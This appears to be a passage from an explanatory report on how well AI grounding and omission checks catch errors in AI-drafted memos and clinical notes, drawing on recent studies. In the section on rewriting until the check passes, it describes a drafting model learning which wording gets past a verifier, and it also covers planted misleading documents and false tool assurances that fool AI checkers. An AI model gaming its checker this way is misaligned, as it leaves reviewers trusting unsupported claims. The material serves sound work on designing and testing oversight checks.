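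Correcting the labels also changed how the models ranked. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which, like balanced accuracy, stops the more common label from dominating the score. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but dropped from second place to fifth, because larger models gained more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model compared, rose from 76.0 to 86.0.

That ten-point gain probably exaggerates the problem. Seo and colleagues examined only the labels that a model had disputed, so their corrections tended to favour models, and they would have missed any error that the models shared with the human labellers. The 79.5% figure still seems to understate the best checkers' performance somewhat, though it is unclear by how much. It could also overstate their performance, because the test labels are public and, as Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge, any model on the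 leaderboard may have seen them in training.

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting errors themselves. *Can We Trust the Judges* (2026) altered correct answers by increasing amounts and measured whether each method's scores fell as the alterations grew. An LLM judge using the small model Gemma 3 4B had a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 is perfect, while a method that combined a larger Gemma model with an entailment model reached −0.96. The difference in model size makes that comparison less clear, but LLM judges generally did worse than the other methods. Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make by accident, and *MiniCheck* left two datasets out of its benchmark for that reason.

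Seo and colleagues also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved eleven of the twelve general models they tested. In their tests, the small MiniCheck model trailed the best large model most clearly on claims that required several steps of reasoning, such as combining facts from different places. A benefits memo that compares a March assessment with a May letter contains claims of this kind.

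### What a reviewer sees

To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose that a batch of memos contains 100 claims, of which 10 are unsupported, and that the check performs like Reader A:

- Of the 90 supported claims, it passes 89%, or about 80, and wrongly flags about 10.
- Of the 10 unsupported claims, it catches 67%, or about 7, and passes about 3.

The officer gets about 17 flags, of which about 7 are right and about 10 are false alarms. The other 83 claims pass, and about 3 of them are unsupported. That is about 4% of the claims that pass, compared with 10% of all the claims before the check.

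The result depends heavily on how many claims were unsupported to begin with. If *p* is that share, *c* the share of unsupported claims that the check catches and *k* the share of supported claims that it passes, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*))

| Unsupported claims per 100 | Flags | Flags that are right | Unsupported claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 (11%) | 0.7 |
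| 10 | 17 | 7 (40%) | 3.3 |
| 30 | 28 | 20 (72%) | 9.9 |

As drafting models improve, a larger proportion of the same check's alarms are false, so an officer might reasonably conclude that the check has got worse.

False alarms also add up over a document. If a check has an 11% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in a memo with ten supported claims is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. A rule that sends every flagged memo to manual review would therefore send most of these fully supported memos.

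The check is much less useful on harder material. On ExpertQA, Reader A passed 70% of supported claims and caught 51% of unsupported ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 claims were unsupported, the check would flag 32 claims, 5 of them correctly. About 7% of the claims that passed would still be unsupported, compared with 10% before the check.

### Rewriting until the check passes

The calculation so far assumes that each claim is checked once. Many systems return a rejected claim to the drafting model, which rewrites it and submits it again, and the check can make a mistake on each new attempt.

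Suppose that every rewrite of a claim is still unsupported and that the check catches each attempt with probability 0.67, independently of earlier attempts. The check catches three in a row with probability 0.67³, or about 0.30, so an unsupported claim passes within three tries about 70% of the time, compared with 33% on a single try.

In the batch of 100 claims, about 7 of the 10 unsupported ones would then pass. Nearly all the supported claims would pass too, since the probability of three false alarms in a row is about 0.001. The officer would see about 3 flags, almost all of them correct. The check would look excellent to the officer, although it would let through twice as many unsupported claims as before.

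Independence is a strong assumption, and if it fails the true figure could be lower or higher. Some checks always give the same verdict on the same words, so resubmitting a claim with trivial changes may achieve nothing. If the check missed the same third of claims at every attempt, the figure would stay at 33%. It would also be lower than independence implies if the drafting model used the rejection to find better evidence or correct the claim. But a model that receives the reasons for each rejection may instead learn which wording passes the check, making later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The office could limit the number of attempts and show the officer how many each claim took.

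Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, point out the same compounding in systems where an AI agent retries a task until an automatic check accepts the result. They also found a similar problem when developers repair their checks until they pass a test. They damaged finished work, counted how often their checks still accepted it, and repaired the checks until there were no wrong acceptances in 209 trials. When they then damaged the work in new ways, without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of it. These checks were fixed rules for agents' output, not models that judge support, but the same risk applies to any check that its developers have tuned against one set of examples.

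One of the faulty checks was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations using patterns built from its own list of known references. A made-up case in a law report that wasn't on the list matched no pattern, so the check never examined it and the document passed.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The claims in LLM-AggreFact mostly concern passages of prose. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested checks on numbers in papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. They hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 sets of work and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that the agent's files gave the same value for the same quantity, and 53 were not.

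Of those 53 numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching entry was for a step that took 1.57 seconds. A benefits memo would have the same fault if it gave the income on a partner's payslip as the applicant's.

Searching the files for the value rarely catches this fault, since the search accepted 87% to 95% of the untraceable numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a deterministic checker, which uses fixed rules and no language model. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to the same value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different values. It certifies the number only if the real value matches better than every decoy and the wording overlaps enough.

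They compared this with an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the passage from the paper, the three best-matching entries from the files and the labelling guide that the human annotators had used. The two made different kinds of error:

| | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Untraceable numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checker | 78 (49%) | 7 (13%) |
| LLM verifier | about 150 (95%) | 19 (36%) |

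The sample contained more certified numbers than a typical paper would. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimate that the deterministic checker certifies about a third of traceable numbers. A refusal to certify is therefore weak evidence that a number is untraceable. In the part of the sample that the researchers kept back until the checker was final, 19 of the 31 numbers it declined to certify were traceable.

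When both methods accepted a number, it was nearly always traceable. Of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. But requiring both to accept a number would have excluded 43 of the 94 traceable numbers in that set. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the deterministic checker certify what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for a person to review.

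### Do the author and the checker make the same mistakes?

A second check helps most when it fails on different claims from the first. Suppose two checks each miss 33% of unsupported claims. If their errors are independent, about 11% of unsupported claims get past both. If they always miss the same claims, the second check catches nothing new and 33% still get through.

The figures from Alfaqeeh and colleagues allow a rough test of whether the two checkers tend to make the same errors. Of the 129 numbers, 35 were untraceable. The LLM verifier wrongly accepted 11 of these and the deterministic checker 6. If their errors were independent, they would both accept about 1.9 of the same untraceable numbers (11 × 6 / 35), and in fact they both accepted one. This gives no sign that the checkers tend to share errors, though the counts are too small to rule out a modest tendency. The two methods also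 weren't fully separate, since the deterministic method chose the entries that the language model saw.

Two language models are more likely to share weaknesses, but they can still make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite *Jev-as-a-Judge*, which tested a decision model and a large general model on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims and found that they were about equally accurate but made different errors. In GauntletScore's own run, Readers A and B both judged 5,911 claims to be supported with high confidence, and they were right about 98.7% of them. Their agreement is a useful signal, although most claims in the benchmark are supported anyway.

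Whether the checker makes the same errors as the model that wrote the draft matters more, and there is less evidence about it. If both models misread a phrase in the same way, the check will pass the misreading. Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that keeping the author and the checker as separate programs, with the checker out of the author's reach, doesn't show that their errors are unrelated. All 19 untraceable numbers that the LLM verifier accepted were real values from the wrong source, which was also by far the most common fault in the papers that the agents wrote. Language models may therefore be worst at catching the mistake they make most often, but the sample had only six untraceable numbers of any other kind, too few to show whether the verifier would do better on those.

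A model may also be lenient towards work from its own family. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM judges recognised and preferred their own writing. Favouritism was a possible concern in the benchmark they used, because its official judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the two OpenAI agents were ranked the most reliable. When the researchers regraded 30 of the 135 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's agents still ranked first. They also ranked first under the deterministic checker, which certified 76% and 63% of their numbers and no more than 17% of any other agent's. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking.

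The regrading showed that the pass rate depends on the judge. On the same 30 submissions, GPT-6 Astra passed 6 for research integrity and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Each judge gave mostly the same results when it repeated the grading, so an office that used only one of them would not have discovered this disagreement by running it several times.

### Do AI checkers trust other tools?

Checks often run in sequence, and a later check may receive the results of an earlier one. If a look-up tool wrongly reported that S1 confirms the applicant's income, an LLM judge given that result might pass the claim without reading S1 closely.

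Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found this kind of deference in models that inspect code for security flaws. They took pairs of functions, one with a real flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and gave the models notes in the style of an automatic analysis tool. Some notes falsely said that the code contained a safety test. These reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely said a safety test was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models often looked for the test and found it.

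Wording the instructions differently didn't reliably help. Having the model verify each note in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when false assurances were present. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. Many recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked them. In the most elaborate version, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed. The reviewing models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whatever the account said, but longer accounts made some models reject good recommendations too. In the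 worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for the two Claude models in the test hardly changed.

The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues always displayed the customer review that exposed the fault, so a model only had to read it. Finding a flaw in code takes several steps of reasoning, which a model can skip by relying on an assurance. The source of the assurance may also matter, since Liu and Gao's notes appeared to come from an independent tool, while Chen and colleagues' accounts appeared to come from the assistant under review.

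Much of the excess suspicion arose because many of the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about. Adding the name to each one sharply reduced the false alarms. An office can likewise label every passage it gives the judge with its document and date. It could also withhold other tools' results until the judge has given a verdict based on those passages.

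## Can a check notice what has been left out?

A grounding check tests only the claims in a draft, so it can't detect that the benefits memo leaves out the doctor's letter. Searching the whole file instead of the cited document doesn't help, because each search is still for evidence about something the memo states.

An LLM judge can be given both the file and the memo and asked whether the memo leaves out anything important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on clinical notes and found that most judges did little better than chance.

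### 500 pairs of clinical notes

The notes resemble those of an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to sign. The transcript is the source, and the note is the material to be checked. In the three human audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes.

To test a judge, researchers need notes that they know are missing a particular fact. Reference notes written by clinicians were a poor starting point because an audit of 98 of them found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript and used other model calls to audit the list. They then used the list to repair the reference note, and called the result the "clean twin". From these they made copies with one planted error each, removing a fact in 298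 copies and adding or altering content in 202.

Removing a fact completely from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

They built eight judges from one GPT-family model by combining three choices. The judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also looks for missing information. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. And it answers once, or eight times with the answers combined. Each judge assessed the flawed notes and their clean twins separately, and the researchers then compared the results within each pair:

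paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that guesses gets 0.5. One of the eight judges scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585.

The table shows paired discrimination for both kinds of error and the percentage of single notes that each judge flagged. It covers 293 of the omission pairs because the researchers had used the consultations behind the other five in an earlier experiment.

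| Judge looks for | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered content | Pairs: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Clean notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
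| Support and gaps | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Support and gaps | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Support and gaps | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Support and gaps | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

All eight judges were good at telling notes with added or altered content from their matched versions (0.79 to 0.94), but poor at telling notes with omissions from theirs (0.50 to 0.63).

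Even these figures overstate what a judge can do in practice, where there is no clean twin to compare with. Suppose a judge scores one clean note 9 and its flawed twin 8, and another clean note 7 and its flawed twin 6. It orders both pairs correctly, so its paired discrimination is a perfect 1. But an office has to choose one cut-off for all its notes. If it flags scores of 8 or below, it catches both flawed notes but also flags a clean one. If it flags scores of 6 or below, it misses the first flawed note.

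The last two columns show that the judge with the best paired result flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two yes/no judges that looked for gaps flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

A Gemini-family model showed the same gap between the two kinds of error, but it did better than the GPT-family judges on single notes. One judge using the Gemini model caught about 20% of the notes with an omission and flagged at most 3.6% of the clean ones. Reasoning can't be turned off in the Gemini model, and the GPT-family judges used none, so it's unclear whether the model or the reasoning explains the better result. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since physicians in a study that Fox and colleagues cite missed planted omissions about as often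 as other planted errors.

### Poems, code and word lists

Language models have the same difficulty outside medicine. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could solve every one of these tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 out of 100 on average, and no model scored above 40 on the code. (The score, called F1, rewards finding the missing lines and penalises naming lines that are still there.)

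The three models tested found nearly all the foreign lines that the researchers inserted into poems, scoring about 99. But the same models scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding lines missing from poems.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on particular parts of its input, because a model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. As support, they report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 when they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. But the marker also identifies where the gaps are, so the improvement doesn't establish the cause.

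These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the task is much easier than checking a memo. A memo paraphrases its sources and is meant to leave out most of their content, so a judge has to decide which omissions matter.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models recognise items that belong in a set with how well they list the whole set. The researchers showed models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in their main series, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.48 when it listed all the words that fit. This matters for review because a person or model checking a list for omissions has to work out what the full list should be. When the researchers planted errors in such lists, models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

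Reasoning nearly removed the difference for the word lists. It raised GPT-5.1's score for listing from 0.67 to 0.98, presumably because the model could apply the rule to each word in turn. Results were mixed when the models had to write tests for computer programs, where they had no simple rule to apply. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's gap between judging and writing from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not reduce GPT-5.1's. Deciding which facts in a case file matter is probably closer to writing tests than to listing words.

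### Remedies that failed

The table of eight judges includes three of the remedies that Fox and colleagues tried. Telling the judge to look for gaps made it flag more notes of both kinds, while replacing yes/no answers with scores made it flag fewer of both. Combining eight answers helped least.

The researchers also edited the wording of a judge that their company uses on real work. Its instructions said that omissions were not errors. After they deleted that line, the judge caught 13.1% of the notes with an omission, down from 16.4%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the catch rate to 25.6% without more false alarms. But the judge was already flagging 12.1% of clean notes, more than the 10% that the researchers consider usable, and its paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

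Finally, they used an optimiser called GEPA, which tries a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it based on its mistakes, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One rewritten prompt for a general judge did well enough on the selection examples to be accepted. On consultations that GEPA had not used, the new prompt improved paired discrimination by only 0.004, far less than the variation between repeat runs.

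These failures occurred when the judges had no reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) per answer, to match the cost and speed of everyday use. The first GEPA search had produced a prompt with instructions to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one, but the judge could not do this within those limits.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

That prompt contained the idea that worked. A judge that asks "Is anything missing?" has nothing in particular to look for, but it can look for a named fact. Fox and colleagues had separately built a pipeline on the same principle:

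1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists about 39 important facts.
2. An audit removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and reports whether it is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A second look tests each report of an absence.
5. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

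The last step matters because the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission in a test subset, while the more usual approach of flagging notes with a low percentage of facts present caught 7.6%. Both methods used the same verdicts and flagged 2.1% of clean notes. The percentage caught fewer omissions because one missing fact in 38 lowers it by less than three points, and it varies by more than that among clean notes.

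The researchers also tested the GEPA prompt again, this time letting the model reason. They ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10. This table compares the two methods on all 293 notes with an omission and 112 clean notes.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
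| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer sees | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Both methods separate flawed notes from clean ones far better than the eight simple judges, but they still miss most omissions. If 15 of 100 notes left something out, the pipeline would flag about 4 of those and 2 of the others, leaving 11 undetected. The single prompt would catch one or two more but raise about three more false alarms. The pipeline's flags may still be worth the extra money to a busy reviewer, because a flag such as "the note doesn't record the clindamycin allergy" takes seconds to verify, while a score of 9 means rereading everything.

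Reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement. Letting a plain judge reason raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, and also giving it the pipeline's list of facts raised it to 0.70. A simpler version of the pipeline, without the audit, reached 0.79 by requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

Listing facts is a weak way to detect fabricated statements, because a fabrication doesn't remove any fact from the note. The pipeline's score for the percentage of facts present gave a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on added or altered content. An office that used the pipeline would still need an ordinary grounding check.

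Both methods also fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but appears elsewhere. In 57 of the pairs, the researchers removed a fact's main statement but left a restatement of it, usually under another heading. The pipeline caught none of these, and the single prompt caught 4, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. A clinician who looks under "Allergies" may not read the plan, where the fact is restated, even though the note arguably omits nothing. The benefits officer faces a similar risk. If the memo mentioned the worsened mobility under "Background" but didn't account for it when applying the mobility test, the pipeline would mark the fact as present. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

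The detection rates are best treated as provisional. The pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them, by listing facts from the transcript, which may inflate its detection rate. No outside clinician has confirmed that clinicians would consider the planted omissions failures. The lead author, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which had produced which judgement, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But he helped to design the pipeline, and Composo, the company behind the study, sells evaluation tools. The team has released the pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can repeat the work.

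### Notes from commercial scribes

Each flawed note in the benchmark has one planted error, while real notes can have many. In a companion study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations used actors, simulations or scenarios that the researchers wrote, and involved no real patients.

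A model searched each note for errors in twelve separate passes. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important candidate errors, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. This falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe with access to the patient's record might have got right. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

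Only 23.1% of the surviving findings were omissions, a much smaller share than in the human audits. This may be partly because the models, when reviewing candidates, upheld 32.2% of those about a wrong dose or measurement but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. Checking a number only requires comparing it with the source, while identifying an omission requires deciding what the note should have contained.

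The overall rate depends just as heavily on the standard of review. The models were instructed to refute candidate failures where possible. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers instead told them to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, and the share of notes with a failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians also judged 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and found that all 13 were genuine failures. The 31.3% therefore reflects a strict standard, and an office that compares scribes by their error rates needs to know which standard was used for each.

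When Fox and colleagues tried both listing methods on 261 of these notes, the rates changed sharply. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the notes in which the models had upheld no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Many of the flags in the second group may be right, since a note that passed a strict review can still leave things out. After the researchers reset the single prompt's cut-off for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. An office would also have to set the cut-off using its own documents.

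The pipeline did better at identifying what was missing. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes that had a verified omission. In 34 of those 45, it named the fact that the earlier review had found missing, although the researchers matched the flags to the review's findings by shared words and did not read each case.

### The missing letter

Applied to the benefits case, the method would start from the file. Without seeing the memo, a model would list the facts in the three documents and grade them against the rule about reliably walking 50 metres. Then it would look for each fact in the memo:

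| Fact | Source | Importance | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant can walk up to 200 metres unaided | S1, March assessment | Critical | Yes |
| This applies on good days | S1, March assessment | Critical | No |
| Monthly income is 1,450 | S2, payslips | Supporting | Yes |
| The doctor says mobility has worsened | S3, May letter | Critical | No |

The method would flag the memo for two missing facts, and the officer would know which documents to open. Because "on good days" is a separate line in the list, the method also catches the memo's omission of that qualification, which was in the March assessment.

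A much simpler check could catch this particular omission. Software could compare the documents in the file with those the memo cites and report that S3 is not cited. This takes no judgement and would never miss an uncited document. However, it would also flag every irrelevant form in a thick file, and it would pass a memo that cited the letter only for the applicant's address.

Neither method can find evidence that was never in the file. If the doctor's letter were still in the post, or if nobody had asked for one, a list drawn from the file would not include it. The office would need a separate list of what a complete file contains, such as a medical report from the past six months. Software could check each file against that list before the drafting model starts, which would reveal that a report was missing but not its contents.

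Someone also has to decide which facts matter, because a file may contain hundreds and a memo that repeated them all would be useless. When Fox and colleagues widened the pipeline's rule to include supporting facts, the wider rule caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but flagged 35.7% of the clean ones, because good notes routinely leave out supporting facts.

Without a written standard, two models grading the importance of the same clinical details agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair, grading a larger set with a written standard, reached 0.66. Even then, the physician who regraded ten of the facts behind the pipeline's flags called only one critical at first, and six after looking at the context.

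The benefits office has an advantage here because its eligibility rule already sets out what counts. It could define as critical any evidence about how far the applicant can walk, how often they can manage it, or what has changed since the last assessment. An experienced officer would have to write that standard and test it on past cases, including some decided by a fact nobody had thought to include.

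## Can every claim be supported and the recommendation still be wrong?

Suppose the benefits office has corrected the memo:

> In March an assessor wrote that the applicant "walks up to 200 metres unaided on good days" (S1). In May the applicant's doctor wrote that the applicant's mobility had worsened (S3). Monthly income is 1,450 (S2). The mobility test is not met. The recommendation is to refuse the application.

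The first three sentences now pass a grounding check, and a search for missing facts finds nothing. The recommendation may still be wrong. One of the documents could be mistaken, for instance, and the conclusion depends on things no document in the file establishes.

### Supported answers that are untrue

An early system for quoting sources had this problem. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions and backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. On a set of ordinary factual questions, human raters found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation.

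The researchers then tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers. When raters saw the quotations, they rated 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When they saw the same answers without quotations, beside the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original model, which gave no quotations, scored 21.2% on this second measure, so learning to quote barely changed how often the model's answers were truthful and informative.

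When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. A stricter judge would have failed both answers, and the raters' comments suggest they knew the answers weren't literally true. But Menick and colleagues also identify a problem that better judging wouldn't solve. A model that must quote a source can't support the true answer if no web page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

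Case files can be lopsided in the same way. An assessor writes down how far the applicant walked, but there may be no record of the days the applicant stayed in bed.

Trick questions exaggerate the gap between whether an answer is supported and whether it is correct, but the gap also exists elsewhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier question-answering research that found a correlation of only 0.45 between an answer being correct and being supported by its source.

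### Sources that are false, outdated or planted

A false source can enter a file by accident, as with a typing error in the March assessment, or on purpose. *ReliableRAG* (2026) simulates the second case. For each question, a language model writes three documents that support the same wrong answer, and the researchers add them to the documents available to the answering model. A claim based on any of the three would pass a grounding check, and a reader who compared the three documents would find that they agree.

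The proposed remedy is to score each document's credibility from 0 to 10. In the most favourable test, the researchers give every Wikipedia passage a 10 and every planted document a 1, which requires knowing in advance which documents are false. In the more realistic test, a model assigns the scores. An office has information that such a model lacks, such as whether a doctor's letter came directly from the surgery or the applicant uploaded it.

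*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a capable model ignores a document that contradicts the correct answer it would otherwise have given. The test uses questions that the model answers correctly without any documents, then adds accurate documents, misleading ones or a mixture.

*Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in medical diagnosis. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, screened 400 photographs of the retina for glaucoma. Three software tools each outlined two structures in the eye and calculated the ratio of their heights, which helps with the diagnosis. A tool that draws the outline in the wrong place still returns a precise-looking number. When the model received all three results, it changed 178 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

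The researchers describe this effect with a measure of how useful evidence is to a particular model:

usable information = log *q*(*y* | *x*, *A*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

Here *q* is the model's probability for the correct answer *y*, first given the case *x* and the evidence *A*, then given the case alone. If the evidence lowers that probability from 80% to 20%, the result is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. A reasoner that could ignore bad evidence would lose nothing on average by seeing it, but a language model can't reliably ignore what is in its prompt.

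Their remedy is to test the evidence before the answering model sees it. A separate checker, which has no access to the answering model's reasoning, looks at the photograph and the tools' results and decides which results to pass on. The table compares this method with three alternatives, using balanced accuracy for the images and ordinary accuracy for the exam questions, where the evidence is retrieved passages.

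| Evidence given to the answering model | Glaucoma (%) | Chest X-rays (%) | Medical exam questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 67.6 | 65.0 |
| Everything | 62.7 | 82.1 | 72.3 |
| A random selection of the same size as the checker's | 63.7 | 80.3 | 71.8 |
| The checker's selection | 73.0 | 83.7 | 72.9 |

For glaucoma, giving the model every tool result barely changed balanced accuracy despite the 178 new errors, so the tools must also have corrected many diagnoses. The checker preserved more of those corrections and let through fewer new errors. The comparison with random selection shows that the improvement came from choosing the right results, not just from giving the model less to read. The checker added little where most of the evidence was already good.

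The same small model served as both the answering model and the checker, so checking didn't require a better model. But the checker accepted about one in five inaccurate measurements, and more when it couldn't see the photograph.

That dependence on the photograph limits how an office could use the method. A checker could compare an income figure with a scanned payslip, but the file contains nothing equivalent for the assessor's "200 metres". The assessment may also have been right in March and wrong by the time of the decision. Software can at least flag evidence that is older than some limit or predates a reported change in the applicant's condition.

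### Sources that are accurate but unrepresentative

Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. The study is real and the quotation may be exact. In a benefits case, the equivalent would be citing only a physiotherapist's note from the applicant's best session in months.

If the file includes the notes from the other sessions, this is an omission, and a list of the file's important facts may reveal it. If the office has only the one note, nothing in the file shows that the session was unusual.

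Restricting the model to trusted sources wouldn't solve this. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for quotations that count against the claim. A forum post, *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, similarly proposes checking the quotation and then searching for evidence that disproves the claim. If such a search finds nothing, the office may still have to ask the physiotherapist how typical the session was.

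### True statements that suggest something false

The corrected memo puts the March assessment before the May letter. A small change makes it misleading:

> The applicant's doctor has reported worsening mobility (S3). A home assessment found that the applicant walks up to 200 metres unaided on good days (S1).

Both sentences are supported, and neither omits a qualification. But an officer could easily conclude that the assessor visited after the doctor's report and found the problem less serious than the doctor thought. A check for omissions would pass this version too, because both facts are present.

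*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of texts with this fault. A language model splits an accurate text into events, the researchers shuffle them, and the model writes a new account in which each event seems to follow from the one before. An account of *n* events has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of events, and the researchers measure disorder as the share of those pairs that are now in the wrong order. Less disorder makes the falsehood harder to detect. Swapping two neighbouring events in an account of ten reverses only one of the 45 pairs, but the decision could depend on the order of those two events.

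A set of statements can suggest more than any one of them establishes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) makes this distinction in studying how truthful evidence can lead AI agents to false beliefs. A check that examines each claim separately does not test what the claims suggest together.

People who know the subject can sometimes spot when an answer presents events in a misleading order. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists assessed AI answers about papers they had written. One answer described how a team tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The expert called it accurate but incomplete, and noted that it misrepresented the order of the tests. A model developer who assessed the same answer noticed missing detail but not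 the problem with the order. This is one example, and having written the paper gave the expert an advantage.

A benefits officer starts with less knowledge of the case. The office could require a date in every factual sentence and have software list the cited documents in date order beside the memo. That would expose the trick above, but it would not expose a misleading contrast between two facts from the same day.

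### Correlation reported as cause

Facts can also suggest a cause that the evidence doesn't establish. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models on six invented business scenarios. In one, labour costs had fallen by an average of 15% at firms that adopted AI. Those firms may have differed in size or industry from firms that didn't adopt it, so the figure doesn't show that another firm would save money by doing so. A strict grounding check might reject the sentence "AI cut labour costs by 15%", but it would pass an accurate statement of the figure followed by "We should adopt AI".

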